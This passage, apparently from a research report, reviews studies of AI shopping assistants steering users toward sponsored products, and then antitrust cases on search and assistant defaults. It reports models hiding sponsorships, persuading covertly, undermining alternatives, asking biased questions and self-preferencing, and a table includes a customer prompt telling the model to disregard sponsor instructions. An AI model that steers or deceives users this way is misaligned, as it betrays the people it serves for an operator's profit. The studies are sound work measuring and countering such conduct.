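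The choice of judge affects the measured rate even when the software works. For the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. A gap of 20 points between two studies could come from the judges alone, so comparisons between models within one study are more reliable.

Maier and colleagues report that their α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86. But 0.81 is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, while 0.86 is a probability, so the gap is about 17 percentage points. The broader finding about wealth and commissions still holds. With GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% never changed the sponsored rate by more than 5 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $5,000 to $200,000 increased it by about 20 points.

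The payday-loan result was even worse than in the original study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in 200 of 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The software counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as promotion, even if the reply warned against the lender or loan. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that these errors occurred in under 2% of cases. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, since the true rate could be nearly 10% even if none of the 30 contained an error. At that rate, the models would still have promoted the lenders in the vast majority of trials.

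### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then tested what customers could do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and left the sponsorship instruction in place.

| Added to the customer's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
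| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer was far less effective, reducing the rate from 45% to 26%.

The successful request asked for a table, but it also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, an instruction the paper's title leaves out. That instruction did nearly as well by itself, and the researchers didn't test a table without it. Customers who care about several things would find it harder to write such a simple rule.

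The bigger difficulty is that customers have to think of asking. Those who trust the assistant have no reason to request a table or look up the flights themselves, and the assistant often gives them no hint that its recommendation may be biased. In the replication, GPT-4o didn't disclose the sponsorship in 71% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. Maier and colleagues suggest that schools teach students to ask for a table. People who did so every time wouldn't need to be suspicious, but few will bother when ordering batteries, and a table is little use through a speaker.

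The request also worked because the model had already been given both flights. If an operator removes the cheaper flight before the model receives the list, even a neutral table will leave that flight out.

### Steering with a question

An assistant can also steer a user by asking the wrong question. Li tested this with invented products and simulated users. In one case, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but pair B is more comfortable and pair A is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about the third feature may truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends B even though A would suit that user better. A user who cares most about comfort would give the same answer, and for them B is the right choice.

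GPT-6 Sol, a far newer model than those in Wu and colleagues' study, wrote the questions. It received either a neutral instruction, a mild reminder that the platform would benefit from selling one of the products, or an explicit instruction to ask about that product's strength and leave out its rival's. A separate recommender received the question and answer but no information about which product had a sponsor.

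Across the 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after either a neutral question or the mild reminder, and 70% of the time after the deliberately biased question. The biased questions led to a worse choice in 12 cases and a better one in none. A simple statistical rule used in place of the language model did about as badly. The problem was the missing information, which a better recommender wouldn't have fixed.

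The mild reminder changed nothing, which is encouraging but doesn't show that newer models resist sponsors in general. The model only had to write a question about two made-up products, which is quite different from choosing between two flights, and the cases were variations on a single template.

An auditor who checks only whether a recommendation follows from the conversation will miss steering through biased questions. A judge model rated every recommendation in 20 of the conversations with biased questions as consistent with what the user had said, although five were clearly worse for the user. The judge flagged the questions as one-sided when it rated them separately.

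### Favourites without a sponsor

Models also favour some sources without any operator asking them to. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and research papers. It compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

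These preferences could outweigh the user's request. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Changing only the site's name on an item also changed how often agents selected it.

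An operator that earned a commission from Booking.com would benefit from such a preference without having to instruct its assistant to favour the site, and the recommendations would look the same as if it had.

Brand preferences seem easier to overcome. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly chose well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical, but that this advantage disappeared once the products differed at all in quality. Song and colleagues similarly reduced the models' preference for certain sites by supplying information missing from the results. Names seem to matter most when a model has little other information, so a small battery shop may gain a lot from publishing complete product details.

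### Do models favour the company that made them?

The company that develops a model often also operates it, so a model's preference for that company's products would be self-preferencing if the company kept it for profit. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly associated their own names with the positive words.

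GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers used the API without telling the model what it was. The preference returned when they added a line saying the model was ChatGPT. When they said it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. The effect also appeared when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies, but the main evidence comes from matching words, a very different task from recommending a product. If the effect does carry over to recommendations, an assistant might favour the company whose name the operator gives it rather than the one that built the model. Siri, for instance, might favour Apple over Google.

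The effect on rankings may be small. In Dubash and Friedler (2026), *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked AI products for various uses. On average, they placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores would justify, and OpenAI's models did this the most. Benchmarks don't measure everything that makes a product useful, so some of that difference might be deserved.

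Agents that write software have shown much stronger preferences. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested coding agents on tasks that required building an AI model into a program. Anthropic's Claude Code chose Anthropic's software library more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. The researchers then told each agent, with made-up figures, that the rival's library was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

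The same Claude model chose Anthropic's library only 16% of the time after reading the same claims through the API, without Claude Code. Testing the model alone would therefore have given the wrong answer about the product. Claude Code includes a description of a tool for working with Anthropic's library, and the model referred to that description when explaining its choice. The description contained no instruction to prefer Anthropic. The tool may also have made Anthropic's library easier to use correctly, which would be a fair reason to choose it.

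### What are real assistants told to do?

None of the sponsorship experiments shows what operators have told deployed assistants to do. Wu and colleagues wrote their own prompts, so they measured how models behave if an operator asks for favouritism, not whether the companies that run ChatGPT, Gemini or any booking website do ask for it.

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a set of tests for advertising in chatbots, cites Perplexity as taking the same approach. If the model that writes the answer doesn't know who the sponsors are, it doesn't matter whether it would favour them when asked. The flight experiments are more relevant to a shop or travel site that puts its commercial priorities in the assistant's instructions.

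Past conversations provide a little evidence about ordinary use. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) examined the first replies to 56 messages from people who clearly wanted to buy something. About 43% of the replies contained recommendation language, but none contained any of the phrases the study used to detect a push to complete a purchase. An assistant told to close sales would presumably have used such phrases more often. But the replies could still have favoured one product over another without them, and a sample of past conversations can't show how an assistant behaves after its operator starts selling ads.

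An operator could also steer users without a system prompt, by training the model to favour certain products or by altering the list of options before it reaches the model. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal either practice.

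## Do people notice steering, and does disclosure protect them?

Users who notice steering can ignore the recommendation, ask for alternatives or change assistants. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how often people notice steering and whether a label helps, in a study of 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books.

### Choosing an e-book

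Each participant picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles costing between $3 and $10. The software treated a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement:** a search page with ten books, the two sponsored ones at the top.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, the sponsored one first, all with their ordinary descriptions.
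- **Persuasion:** the same chatbot, with instructions to push the sponsored books strongly and never mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled persuasion:** a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with "Sponsored" labels and a warning that it would promote some products.
- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push the sponsored books subtly enough that nobody would notice.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
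|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first barely raised that share, and the difference between search and chat placement could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added 34 percentage points. So most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about the books, and very little from their order or the chat format.

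Order probably matters more when people can't see the alternatives. These participants had five or ten books in front of them and presumably some idea of what they like to read. In the Swiss battery experiment, people heard one offer at a time, and half took the first one.

The persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It often linked the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes and sometimes added praise that the catalogue didn't support, but it rarely made plainly false claims. It also attached warnings and caveats to the other books, or described them so flatly that readers had no reason to want them.

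Participants' choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with the chatbot hedging about the other books or underselling them. The lavish praise showed no clear association, but the chatbot almost always used it, so its effect is hard to measure. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, these associations don't show what caused the participants' choices.

Concealed persuasion had about 40% of the effect of open persuasion, measured against chat placement. When concealing persuasion, the models wrote descriptions of more even length and undersold the other books much less. An operator that wants to avoid detection would therefore give up some sales, but it would still sell far more sponsored books than by placement alone.

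None of the five models tested was reliably more persuasive than another. Under the persuasion instructions, participants chose sponsored books 48% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's result is surprising because the same model was fairly reluctant to recommend sponsored flights in Wu and colleagues' study. But those flights were far more expensive than the alternatives, whereas the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so Claude had less reason to avoid recommending them. In the persuasion and concealed versions, the researchers also told the models that participants had consented to being deceived, which a real operator could claim falsely.

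### How many people noticed

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books they thought the shop had favoured. A participant's detection score is the percentage of their picks that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero. The table shows the average score for each group.

The scores are low mainly because few people noticed anything. More than three-quarters of the persuasion group never became suspicious. People who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. On average, 80% of the books they named in the persuasion group were sponsored, compared with 68% in the concealed group.

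Some people say yes when asked about bias, regardless of what they have seen. About 11% of participants in the two placement groups said yes, and most of the books they named had no sponsor. The share was 14.6% under concealed persuasion, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

The score is harder to interpret for the labelled group. Every sponsored book had a label, yet 60% of participants reported no bias. Some may have missed the labels, but others probably saw them and didn't count a labelled promotion as bias. The 35.1% therefore probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored.

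The researchers also used their own chatbots. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most research on AI shopping advice is similarly limited because it uses models' APIs instead of the products consumers use. People might find steering easier or harder to notice in a finished assistant.

### Were the readers worse off?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book was 33% with search placement, 30% with chat placement and 38% or 39% in the three persuasion groups, and these differences could all be due to chance. People in the persuasion groups should have taken the money more often if the chatbot had talked them into books they didn't want, but they did not. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction.

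The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, 3 points with chat placement and 1 point with search placement. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and five switched from the dollar to the book. That left 32% keeping their book, the same as in the search group.

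This is good evidence that persuasion didn't leave many people with books they thought worthless. But the $1 offer is a crude measure of what they lost, because it detects a loss only when the book's value to the person falls from above $1 to below it. Suppose, with invented values, that the chatbot moves someone from a book worth $6 to them to one worth $3. They would keep either book. Someone moved from a book worth 80 cents to one worth 10 cents would take the dollar either way. The result is also imprecise, since the data would also fit a keep rate 5 percentage points lower with persuasion than with search.

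Participants also decided before reading any of the books. A glowing description can raise expectations of a book without making it any better, and the study didn't follow participants long enough to see whether they were disappointed. The researchers couldn't deliver the e-books and paid participants the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.

The fall after the debriefing doesn't prove harm either. Some people may have realised they preferred another book. Others may have resented the manipulation and given up a book they would have enjoyed.

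The study's design limits how much harm it could show. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random from those that matched the request, so on average they suited people as well as the others did. A steered reader could still miss their favourite of the five. A real operator, however, might promote whatever has the highest margin. It might also use its data to match sponsored books to readers, which could leave them better off. The books were also free, so nobody could overpay, which is the main risk for someone buying batteries or a flight.

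The experiment shows that a model instructed to steer people can redirect many of their choices without most of them noticing. It can't show how much this would cost people when they pay for the products, or how often operators give such instructions.

### What a label adds

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. The data fit anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the drop could be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that labels are useless. The comparison is also slightly less secure than one within a single experiment, because the researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. Labels of this kind don't solve the problem, though, since most people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

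One reason may be that the label identified the sponsored book but didn't explain the chatbot's behaviour. A reader who sees "Sponsored" knows that somebody paid, but may not realise that the chatbot has also played down the other four books because of that payment.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative disclosure, but for political persuasion instead of shopping. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

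The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a notice that it was an AI. Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. The AI notice probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

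An assistant could disclose its commercial instructions in the same way, for example by saying that it has been told to favour three airlines. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for shopping. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that operators might not describe their instructions honestly.

### Less trust without more protection

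A disclosure can make people think less of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no warning, they trusted the chatbot slightly less and considered it less objective, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship.

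Flattery about a quarrel is quite different from advice about batteries, but the result is still a reason not to treat lower trust as evidence of protection. The warning was also general, describing what the chatbot "may" do, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read what their own chatbot was trying to do. That could explain why only one of the two disclosures worked, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

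Advertising disclosures lower trust too. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin, Lin and Zhang (2026) in which an ad disclosure on a product the user had asked for made the AI seem less neutral and so less trustworthy. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot whose replies contained no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People rated the replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than those with no ads. When the ads were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

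Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Many saw the product mentions but didn't think of them as advertising. Few clicked on the disclosure, which sat in a corner of the screen, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead. An assistant that answered such questions truthfully might help more than a small notice, but one instructed to hide its sponsors would give a misleading answer.

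If labelling is voluntary, these reactions give operators an incentive to hide their advertising. An operator that labels an ad loses some trust, while one that slips the same product into the answer without a label may gain some.

A rule that made everyone label their ads would remove that advantage, and it might also change where operators put them. *LLMAdBench* had people compare versions of the same answer with the same ad in different places. People preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer but a labelled ad after the answer, which was also where they said they would be most likely to click it. So labelling can make a separate ad the best choice for both users and advertisers. However, nobody in the study clicked anything. The rest of the answer was also always the same, so the result is about where ads go, not about steered recommendations.

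### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure can also make advisers behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They gave inflated advice, and inflated it further when they had to disclose how they were paid. People who saw the disclosure discounted the advice, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than people who saw no disclosure.

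The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned people, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. A language model won't necessarily do either. In the e-book experiment, the models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them, though they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. But the operator decides how hard its assistant sells. A firm that has met its legal duty to disclose might feel entitled to write more aggressive instructions, and it has a financial reason to do so if it expects users to discount sponsored advice. A duty of loyalty would limit how the operator could act on its conflict of interest, which disclosure leaves in place.

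### Why experience doesn't reveal a missing option

Qiu and Mei point out that there is no established way to detect or disclose influence through framing. Omission is even harder to disclose, because a label can mark only something the user sees. The e-book experiment didn't test omission, since participants always saw all five books.

People often learn from bad advice by regretting it, but regret requires some idea of the alternative. In the earlier battery example, pack A was worth 10 to the user and pack B was worth 8. Someone who hears only about B finds out that it is worth 8. They would have the same experience if A didn't exist and B were the best pack on sale.

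Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why buying more batteries doesn't help:

odds of steering after a purchase = odds before × P(experience | steering) / P(experience | honest advice)

If the user's experience is equally likely under steering and honest advice, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. Even after a hundred satisfactory orders, the user has no more evidence about whether the assistant is steering them than after one.

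Steering should produce somewhat more disappointments. Suppose an honest assistant picks a satisfactory pack of batteries 90% of the time and a steering one does so 80% of the time. A user of the steering assistant who initially thinks it equally likely to be honest or steering would need about 67 purchases before the evidence typically favoured steering by 20 to 1. Few households buy batteries that often. The calculation also assumes that the user knows both percentages, but someone who has used only the steering assistant can't observe the 90% figure.

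A steered recommendation can also meet every requirement the user stated. In Li's simulated shopping conversations, all 40 recommendations stayed within the user's budget even after deliberately biased questions, so checking the price against the budget would not have revealed the steering.

Users can learn about a missing option only from outside the conversation, such as from a shop's price, a friend's recommendation or another assistant's answer. Maier and colleagues recommend asking for a comparison table, but this helps only with options the model already has. People who use an assistant to avoid shopping around are the least likely to make an outside comparison.

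## What have courts decided about defaults?

Asking a second assistant is one of the few ways to find out what the first one left out, but it works only if other assistants can reach users and stay in business. Competition law protects their chance to do so. In cases about defaults, judges look mainly at whether a company kept its rivals from competing for users, rather than whether it gave those users good recommendations.

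A company may normally preinstall its own product or pay another company to preset it. Bidding for a default is a form of competition, much like bidding for the best shelf in a supermarket. It becomes unlawful foreclosure when a dominant company, without sufficient justification, uses defaults to close off so many routes to customers that rivals can't compete effectively. Competition and foreclosure can be hard to tell apart, because a company with the best product can often afford the highest bid, but winning every time may also stop anyone else from developing a better product.

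### The test from the Microsoft case

American judges use a test from *United States v. Microsoft*, a 2001 federal appeals court decision. Microsoft had a monopoly in PC operating systems. Netscape's web browser threatened that monopoly because developers could write programs for the browser instead of for Windows. Microsoft's contracts stopped computer makers from removing its own browser, Internet Explorer, and rewarded internet providers for promoting it over Netscape.

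Under the test, the plaintiff has to show that the company has monopoly power and that its conduct harmed competition, not just one competitor. The company can then offer a justification, such as a better or cheaper product. If it does, the plaintiff has to disprove the justification or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The judges found against Microsoft even though anyone could download Netscape, because Microsoft had closed off the most efficient ways of reaching users. The government only had to show that Microsoft's conduct seemed reasonably capable of significantly helping it keep its monopoly, not that Netscape would have weakened Windows without the contracts.

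### What Google bought

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta applied this test to Google. He ruled that it had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September, in which Mehta decided on remedies, describes three kinds of contract:

- Apple and Mozilla made Google the preset search engine in their browsers, in return for a share of its advertising revenue.
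- Android phone makers that wanted Google's app store, the Play Store, also had to preinstall Google's search box and its browser, Chrome.
- Phone makers and mobile carriers received a share of revenue, with the highest rates for devices on which Google was the only preinstalled search engine.

Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021, about 18% of its advertising revenue. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In the 2024 ruling, Mehta found that Google's contracts with these partners covered about half of all US search queries. Another 20% went through the default in Chrome, which Google controls.

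Mehta found that the contracts shut rivals out of a large part of the market and deprived them of the queries they needed to improve. Records of what people type and click improve a search engine's results, especially for rare queries, which Google sees far more often than Bing. Better results attract more users, more users attract advertisers, and the advertising revenue pays for the next default contracts. Google could raise the price of its text ads and lose few advertisers.

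The payments also discouraged companies from entering the market. Apple had the money and customers to build its own search engine, but its executive Eddy Cue testified that he couldn't disagree that Google's payments were a reason not to.

Mehta credited Google's success to the quality of its search engine, its steady innovation and its brand, as well as to its contracts. He refused to make Google sell Chrome partly because he couldn't attribute enough of its dominance to illegal conduct.

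It is also uncertain how much rivals would gain from more data. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's data would improve Bing's results only modestly. Mehta pointed out that they studied desktop computers, where Bing is already the default in Microsoft's browser and about as good as Google. On phones, where Bing had 1.3% of queries and Google had 94.9%, extra data could help much more. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the gain on phones would be.

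### Why Google can still pay for defaults

The plaintiffs, the US Department of Justice and a large group of states, wanted Mehta to ban nearly all of Google's payments for search. He agreed that a ban could open the market but refused to impose one.

To illustrate his worry, suppose that of every 100 people who buy a certain phone, 95 use Google if it is the default and 60 use it if a rival is the default.

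| | Google | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Users if it is the default | 95 | 40 |
| Users if the other company is the default | 60 | 5 |
| Yearly earnings per user | $10 | $5 |
| Most it would pay for the default | $350 | $175 |

Both companies are bidding for the same 35 people, but Google earns twice as much from each, so it can win by paying the phone maker slightly more than $175. If a court bans Google from paying, the phone maker can keep Google as the default without being paid or take money from the rival. But the rival no longer has to outbid Google, so it can offer much less than $175. The phone maker receives less money either way, and if it keeps Google, Google saves the entire payment.

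Economists for both sides agreed that payments to partners would probably fall, at least at first. Mozilla testified that losing the revenue could put its Firefox browser out of business. Samsung said it might raise prices or remove features from its phones. Both companies had an interest in keeping the money, and Mehta acknowledged that he couldn't predict which harms would occur, but he thought the risk was large enough to reject the ban.

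Mehta also cited the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, in which making Bing the default in every desktop browser left users worse off. The plaintiffs hadn't proposed the delayed choice screen that looked best in that study. They wanted choice screens when people first used a device and once a year after that, and he rejected these too. He didn't think courts should redesign products, and the evidence from Europe suggested that few people would switch.

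Mehta admitted that continued payments would preserve the incentives that had kept the market from changing. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the remedies therefore fail to address the conduct at the centre of the case. The plaintiffs' economist predicted that a payment ban could move 31% of queries to competitors, though Mehta considered her assumptions unrealistic. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

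### What Google has to do instead

The judgment lasts six years. It limits the terms of Google's contracts and gives competitors some help in catching up.

| Issue | Decision |
|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | Google can't stop a partner from carrying a rival search engine, browser or AI product |
| Bundling | Google can't require partners to take Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to get the Play Store, or tie payment for one of them to another |
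| Length of deals | Google can't make a revenue share depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year |
| Data | Google must share some of its search index and records of how people use its results, but no advertising data |
| Search results and ads | Google must supply both to qualified competitors for five years, mostly on ordinary commercial terms |
| Favouring its own products | Mehta imposed no ban |

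A phone maker can now choose Google for one device or search box and a competitor for another without losing all its revenue from Google. In the hypothetical auction, this lets a rival bid for a small part of the phone maker's business. Google still has an advantage in each of those smaller auctions because it earns more per user.

### How AI assistants entered the case

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Cue later testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had declined for the first time in 22 years. He thought this was probably because people were using AI chatbots.

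Mehta saw AI companies as the first competitors in over a decade with a real chance of challenging Google. This made him more willing to let Google's payments for defaults continue, because investors were giving AI companies enough money to compete for those defaults. OpenAI, for example, had recently raised $40 billion, enough to cover two years of Google's payments to Apple at the 2022 rate. But OpenAI also needed that money for research and computing, while Google could pay from its profits.

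The restrictions on exclusive deals cover Google Assistant and the Gemini app so that Google can't repeat its methods in a new market. But Judge Mehta never found Google's assistant contracts illegal. In 2023, he ruled for Google on the plaintiffs' claims about its voice assistant before trial. American law on assistant defaults is therefore much less settled than one might infer from the Gemini restrictions.

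Under a January 2025 contract, Google pays Samsung to preinstall Gemini and make it the assistant that opens when someone holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". Samsung receives fixed payments, a bounty for each activated device, and a share of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue. The contract lets Samsung offer other assistants and assign them to other buttons or wake words.

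Perplexity, a smaller AI company, got much less from a deal with Motorola. Its app came preinstalled but wasn't on the home screen and had no wake word. Both contracts are non-exclusive, but a user who presses a button without thinking is far more likely to reach Gemini on a Samsung phone than Perplexity on a Motorola.

The data remedies may help assistants at a later stage. A chatbot needs current information to recommend a product, and a Google executive testified that it would have to get this from a search index or retailers' databases. OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results, but Google declined. Under the judgment, AI companies can apply for data and search results, which might help a rival assistant find the small battery shop. The assistant would probably still have to get current prices and stock from the shop.

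A second decision, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (5 December 2025), settled which AI products the judgment covers. To be covered, a product must have answering questions on a wide variety of topics as one of its principal functions. Gemini clearly qualifies, but a Google tool that only compared prices and bought things might not. The restrictions apply only to Google, so Apple and Amazon can still sign exclusive deals for their assistants unless another law or judgment prohibits it.

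### The appeal

Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but reverse the decision letting it share revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states say that without a ban, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

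Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's filing, which argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The principle is sound, but the judges still have to decide whether Google competed on the merits. In the hypothetical auction, Google wins because it earns $10 from each user. Those earnings could come from a better search engine, from the scale that earlier defaults gave Google, or both.

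The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to prioritize the case so it could hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, the two sides have kept arguing in the trial court about what the judgment requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google told Mehta the enforcers were demanding measures that went beyond his order.

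### Europe's Android case

In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over similar practices. The Commission mainly objected to tying, which means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. Phone makers needed the Play Store because their customers expected it, and Google licensed it only to companies that also preinstalled its search app and Chrome.

Phone makers could still add rival apps, and users could download them. The Commission argued that this wasn't enough because people tend to use the apps already on their phones. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android phones went through Google, compared with fewer than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Bing.

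This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of preinstallation, since people who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people do. But the American experiment on changing defaults showed that the effect is real.

The Commission also objected to contracts that stopped phone makers from selling devices with unapproved versions of Android, such as Amazon's Fire OS. These contracts could block a company that wanted to build a phone with a different search engine or assistant, instead of just adding an app to a phone running Google's version.

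Google had shared revenue with some phone makers and carriers that preinstalled no rival search engine on an agreed range of devices. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's finding against these deals. It found errors in the Commission's analysis, including its test of whether an equally efficient rival could have afforded to match the payments. The court upheld most of the Commission's other findings and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

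On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal against a 4.1 billion euro antitrust fine. The judges agreed that the preinstallation requirements and the restrictions on other versions of Android could limit competition, and rejected Google's argument that its conduct was objectively justified, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026). The fine remains the EU's largest in an antitrust case, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU top court upholds record 4.1 billion euro Google fine*. It is about $4.7 billion, equal to roughly twelve weeks of Google's payments to Apple in 2022.

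The American and European judges agreed that the option to download a rival doesn't by itself make preinstallation deals lawful. They reached different results on payments for exclusivity. The General Court found that the Commission hadn't proved its case, but it didn't declare such payments harmless. The judgment on tying is more relevant to assistants, because a phone maker that needs the Play Store would find it hard to refuse Gemini if Google insisted on both.

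### ChatGPT's place in Siri

One lawsuit is directly about an assistant. In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They allege that Apple made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's own software, which gave OpenAI requests that xAI's chatbot, Grok, couldn't compete for. They also accuse Apple of holding back rival chatbots in its App Store rankings. Apple and OpenAI deny breaking the law. Later that year, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case, but he did not decide whether the allegations were true.

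According to Mehta's September opinion, Apple built ChatGPT into its devices in exchange for a share of revenue. This resembles Google's search deals, but Siri still receives requests first, and ChatGPT helps with only some of them.

xAI may find foreclosure difficult to prove. An expert witness for Google testified in 2025 that most ChatGPT queries seemed to come from desktop computers. If so, ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone covered a much smaller share of the chatbot market than Google's contracts covered of the search market. xAI could reply that requests made through Siri are especially valuable because the user is already holding the phone and may want it to perform a task.

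Apple reportedly plans to let people choose other companies' AI services for some features. That would weaken a complaint about exclusivity in future, but it wouldn't resolve whether the original arrangement was lawful or whether rivals lost users they can't easily win back.

### Do the arguments apply to assistants?

The simplest argument for defaults is that they save effort. People expect a new phone to work, and most would pick Google anyway. This argument is stronger for assistants than for search engines, because something has to answer when a person presses the button or speaks. It justifies having a default, but it doesn't justify making the alternatives worse. A phone could come with one assistant and still let its owner assign the same button and wake word to another.

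Default payments also help fund phones and browsers. Verizon testified that its revenue from Google helped offset billions of dollars in phone subsidies. It is unclear how much of this money reaches customers. With assistants, the highest bidder may also be the one that steers people towards profitable products. Suppose the two bidders in the earlier auction are equally good assistants, but one earns $5 per user from honest advice and the other earns $10 by steering. If users don't notice, the second can pay twice as much for the default.

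The phone may then be cheaper, but its owner loses part of the savings by making worse purchases. Similarly, a search engine that shows more ads can afford a higher bid, but people can at least see most of those ads. The auction favors whichever company earns the most from users, and courts could miss this if they treat every high bid as a sign of a better product.

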